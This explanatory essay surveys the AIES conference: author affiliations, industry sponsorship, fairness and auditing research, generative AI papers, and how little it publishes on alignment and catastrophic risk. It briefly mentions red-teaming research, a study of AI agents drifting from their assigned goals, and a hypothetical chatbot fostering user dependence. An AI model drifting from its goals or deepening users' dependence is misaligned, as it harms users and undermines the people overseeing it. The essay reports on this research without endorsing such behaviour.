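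### Where the authors work

In 2021 AIES asked authors to list their paper's main disciplines on its first page, to help the chairs find reviewers. No one seems to have counted the answers, or studied the countries and employers of AIES authors over several years. The closest thing is *How diverse is an AI ethics conference?* (2022), a post by an Oxford participant on the website of Unitary, an AI company.

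The participant went through the talks by hand and recorded the country of every author's institution. American and British institutions dominated, and most of the others were in Western Europe. In the post, the participant mentions only Japan, Singapore and India from other continents. The American lead was larger in the main track than among the students. The participant did not record authors' nationalities, but had the impression that their backgrounds were more varied than the locations of their institutions.

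Six of the 125 talks (5%) had authors from companies. The post lists the companies as IBM, LinkedIn, Microsoft, Arthur AI, the German credit agency SCHUFA and Upturn, although Upturn is a non-profit.

The total of 125 does not match the Oxford programme, which lists only 83 talks by authors, 52 from the main track and 31 by students. Adding the six invited talks and 36 entries for online posters gives exactly 125, so the participant may have counted those too, although according to the post the data cover lightning talks. If so, some papers were counted more than once, since nine online posters appeared on both days. Using a smaller total would not change the conclusion much, since six talks would be 7% of all 83 or 12% of the 52 in the main track.

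Companies are far more visible at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) found that 735 of 1,898 NeurIPS papers (39%) had at least one author from industry. Industry researchers probably have more reason to publish new methods than criticism of how their employers use them. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reviewed 161 studies of how companies try to develop AI responsibly and found that only about 20% had an industry author, while 87% had an academic one.

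American institutions lead the wider field too. *Whose fairness?* (2026) examined 692 publications on AI bias and found the United States ahead in all five subject areas. Its lead was greatest in general fairness research. Researchers in areas such as medicine apply the definitions and benchmarks from this research, so if the definitions reflect the concerns of a few countries, the applied work will too.

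The Oxford participant similarly complained that discussion of race centred on the United States and that few papers looked at groups such as Roma people in Eastern Europe. The range of subjects was wider by 2025. That year's conference, in Madrid, had papers on caste and religion in India, stereotypes in Spanish-language models, and refugee allocation in Germany, and student posters on Brazil's courts and on Islamic ethics in Indonesia. The authors did not necessarily work in those countries.

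In *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators*, a paper at the 2025 conference in Madrid, Sourojit Ghosh and three colleagues asked AIES and its closest equivalent, ACM's conference on fairness, accountability and transparency (FAccT), to create special tracks for research on the "Global South". They also asked both conferences to stop requiring attendance, because visas and travel are expensive and complicated for scholars from those countries. The 2026 AIES call for papers listed "Marginalized, Indigenous, and Global South perspectives" as a topic, but AIES kept the attendance rule.

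### Sponsors

Companies and other organisations can sponsor AIES at four levels, from $5,000 to $30,000. Sponsors get some free registrations and are acknowledged on the website, at the opening session and in the proceedings. Those who pay $20,000 or more also get a table at the venue. In Madrid, AIES thanked sponsors at every level. At the 2026 prices, one sponsor at each level would bring in $65,000, about as much as 186 society members paying Madrid's early in-person fee.

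Published criticism of such sponsorship is mostly about other conferences. According to VentureBeat's *What Big Tech and Big Tobacco research funding have in common*, Abdalla and Abdalla pointed out that FAccT had received money from large technology companies every year. They argued that company funding can shape research unintentionally if applicants and funders have different views of what ethics is. Princeton CITP's *The tech industry controls CS conference funding. What are the dangers?* (2022) looked at the sponsors of 25 leading computer science conferences from 2019 to 2021. Facebook, Apple, Amazon, Microsoft and Google were among the ten sponsors that supported the most conferences.

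FAccT's organisers paused Google's sponsorship in 2021, after the company's ethical AI team lost Timnit Gebru and then Margaret Mitchell, according to Times Higher Education's *Conference suspends Google sponsorship after ethics experts exit*. Michael Ekstrand, one of the organisers, said that the executive committee had judged this to be in the community's best interests. But VentureBeat's *AI ethics research conference suspends Google sponsorship* noted that DeepMind, which has the same parent company as Google, was also a sponsor.

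AIES defends sponsorship by saying that it keeps fees low and pays for students to attend. That is a real benefit, particularly now that authors have to travel. Under the published terms, sponsors have no say in which papers AIES accepts, and double-blind review makes it harder to favour their employees. Critics worry more about what people choose not to study or say, which review cannot fix. Still, AIES has given critics of the industry a prominent place. Mohamed Abdalla, one of the two researchers who criticised conference funding, had a paper in the opening discussion session in Madrid. The paper is a guide to resistance by technology workers.

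Company researchers also help to run the conference, as IBM's Rossi and Varshney did in Montreal and Madrid. A chair has more influence over the conference than a company with a table outside the auditorium, though neither role is evidence of bias.

### Fairness, explanation and auditing

The Oxford participant sorted the 2022 programme into four themes: auditing and regulation, alignment and decision-making, explainability, and social bias. Explainability researchers try to show people why a system reached a particular decision.

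Several Oxford papers tested whether a system can discriminate by race or gender if nobody tells it anyone's race or gender. In two of them, other information could stand in for the missing label. Hammaad Adam and colleagues found that models could identify patients' self-reported race from clinicians' notes even after the researchers removed explicit references to it. Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues found that removing demographic information from a tool that picks an audience for advertising did not reliably prevent a biased audience.

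A study from LinkedIn by Nil-Jana Akpinar and colleagues examined bias in systems that recommend people to connect with. People who already have many connections tend to gain more. The researchers found that common interventions like requiring the system to show members of two groups equally often, which looks fair at any one moment, did not stop bias from growing in the long run.

In *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*, Birhane, Ruane and colleagues (2022) analysed 526 AIES and FAccT papers from 2018 to 2021 to see how much they discussed the people whom AI systems harm. They labelled a paper "concrete" if it dealt with existing applications or particular groups of people, and "abstract" if it relied on universal principles, thought experiments or mathematical definitions without that context. They also recorded whether a paper mentioned any effects of algorithms on people.

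| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIES: concrete | 38% | 51% | 32% | 64% |
| FAccT: concrete | 56% | 49% | 68% | 54% |
| AIES: no mention of effects on people | 70% | 61% | 39% | 34% |
| FAccT: no mention of effects on people | 12% | 32% | 28% | 22% |

AIES papers were at first much more abstract than FAccT papers, but by 2021 AIES had the larger share of concrete papers. The share of AIES papers that ignored effects on people halved, mostly before AIES separated from the main AAAI conference. The jump in concrete papers in 2021 is only one year's result, and the earlier figures had fluctuated. Two people independently read and labeled 91% of the papers, and they agreed on nearly all of them.

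Birhane and colleagues thought most papers were still too shallow. Their main example was research on COMPAS, an American tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Many researchers tested mathematical definitions of fairness on its data without asking why the police arrest some groups more often, or whether a better prediction tool would help those groups.

A philosopher could fairly object that abstract work is sometimes useful because it applies to more than one case. A proof that two definitions of fairness conflict holds in hospitals as well as courts. The authors accepted that abstraction can be valuable and that their two labels were crude. Their stronger criticism is of researchers who use real arrest data but ignore where it came from.

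### The arrival of generative AI

None of the 52 main-track talks in Oxford had "generative" or "large language model" in its title. In Montreal a year later, about a dozen of the 66 talks had titles about language models, image generators or other generative systems. Their topics included AI art's effects on artists, gender bias in ChatGPT's translations, and who deserves credit for what a generative model produces. In Madrid, about a quarter of the papers had such titles, judging by the first 50 in the guide.

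Older questions often carried over to the new systems. Researchers who had studied bias in hiring software began to study bias in language models that assess job applicants. Auditing expanded to include red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does. "Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?", by Michael Feffer and colleagues, was named best paper at the San Jose conference.

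Two Madrid papers questioned the tests that developers use to evaluate models. Maria Eriksson and colleagues reviewed research on benchmarks and found that many lack a clear definition of what they are supposed to measure. A model can then get a high score without anyone knowing what the score means. Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues argued that common evaluations measure what a model does but not how it affects its users' perceptions and behaviour. A chatbot might give harmless answers in a test and still make a lonely user more dependent on it over several months.

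Governance was another large subject in Madrid. At least nine papers dealt with the EU's AI Act or another European AI law, and one was about whether AI companies had kept their voluntary commitments to the White House.

### Alignment and catastrophic risk

AIES has always been open to research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act on the right goals or values, but it has published much less on catastrophic risk. The 2021 call for papers included both "existential risks posed by the development of AI systems" and the philosophy of alignment with human values in a long list of example subjects, which was mainly about present-day uses of AI.

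Two of Oxford's 52 main-track talks addressed the long term directly. Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone surveyed AI's potential long-term impacts, while Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen considered current and near-term AI as a "potential existential risk factor". AI could be such a factor without causing a catastrophe by itself, for example by making a war more likely or weakening a society's ability to respond to one.

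In Madrid, 11 of the 238 accepted papers (just under 5%) had "alignment", "aligning" or "misalignment" in their titles, referring to the behaviour of AI systems. None of the 238 titles contained "existential" or "catastrophic". Most of the 11 papers were about whose values or preferences a system should follow, as in the session "Alignment with Whom?". Researchers worried about catastrophe usually ask instead whether people could keep control of a very capable system at all. In one poster closer to that concern, Rauno Arike and colleagues evaluated "goal drift", the tendency of an AI agent to move away from the goal it was given.

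Some papers discuss these risks only in the text, not in the title. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used a language model to read the full text of 1,775 papers from AIES and FAccT and 1,780 on AI safety. Three-quarters of the AIES and FAccT papers never referred to AI safety, and another 21% referred to it without engaging with it in any depth. Of the safety papers, 60% never referred to AI ethics.

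That leaves about 4% of the AIES and FAccT papers. Some rejected the safety researchers' concerns, for example by arguing that attention to future threats obscures the harm AI already does. Others tried to combine the two fields. The two fields overlapped most directly on value alignment, because safety researchers have methods for training a model to follow values and ethicists ask whose values those should be.

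The 4% figure is less certain than the three-quarters figure. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the model's ratings of 272 papers against their own, and at first the two sets agreed only moderately. They then read the model's explanations and revised their ratings where they found them convincing, so the higher agreement they reported was not independent. They also pooled papers from AIES and FAccT, and the two conferences may differ.

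In 2026 AIES added "Control, alignment, and scalable oversight of AI systems" to its list of topics. Scalable oversight means finding ways for people to supervise AI systems whose work is too difficult or too extensive to check directly. The list had 30 entries, and existential risk no longer appeared in it.
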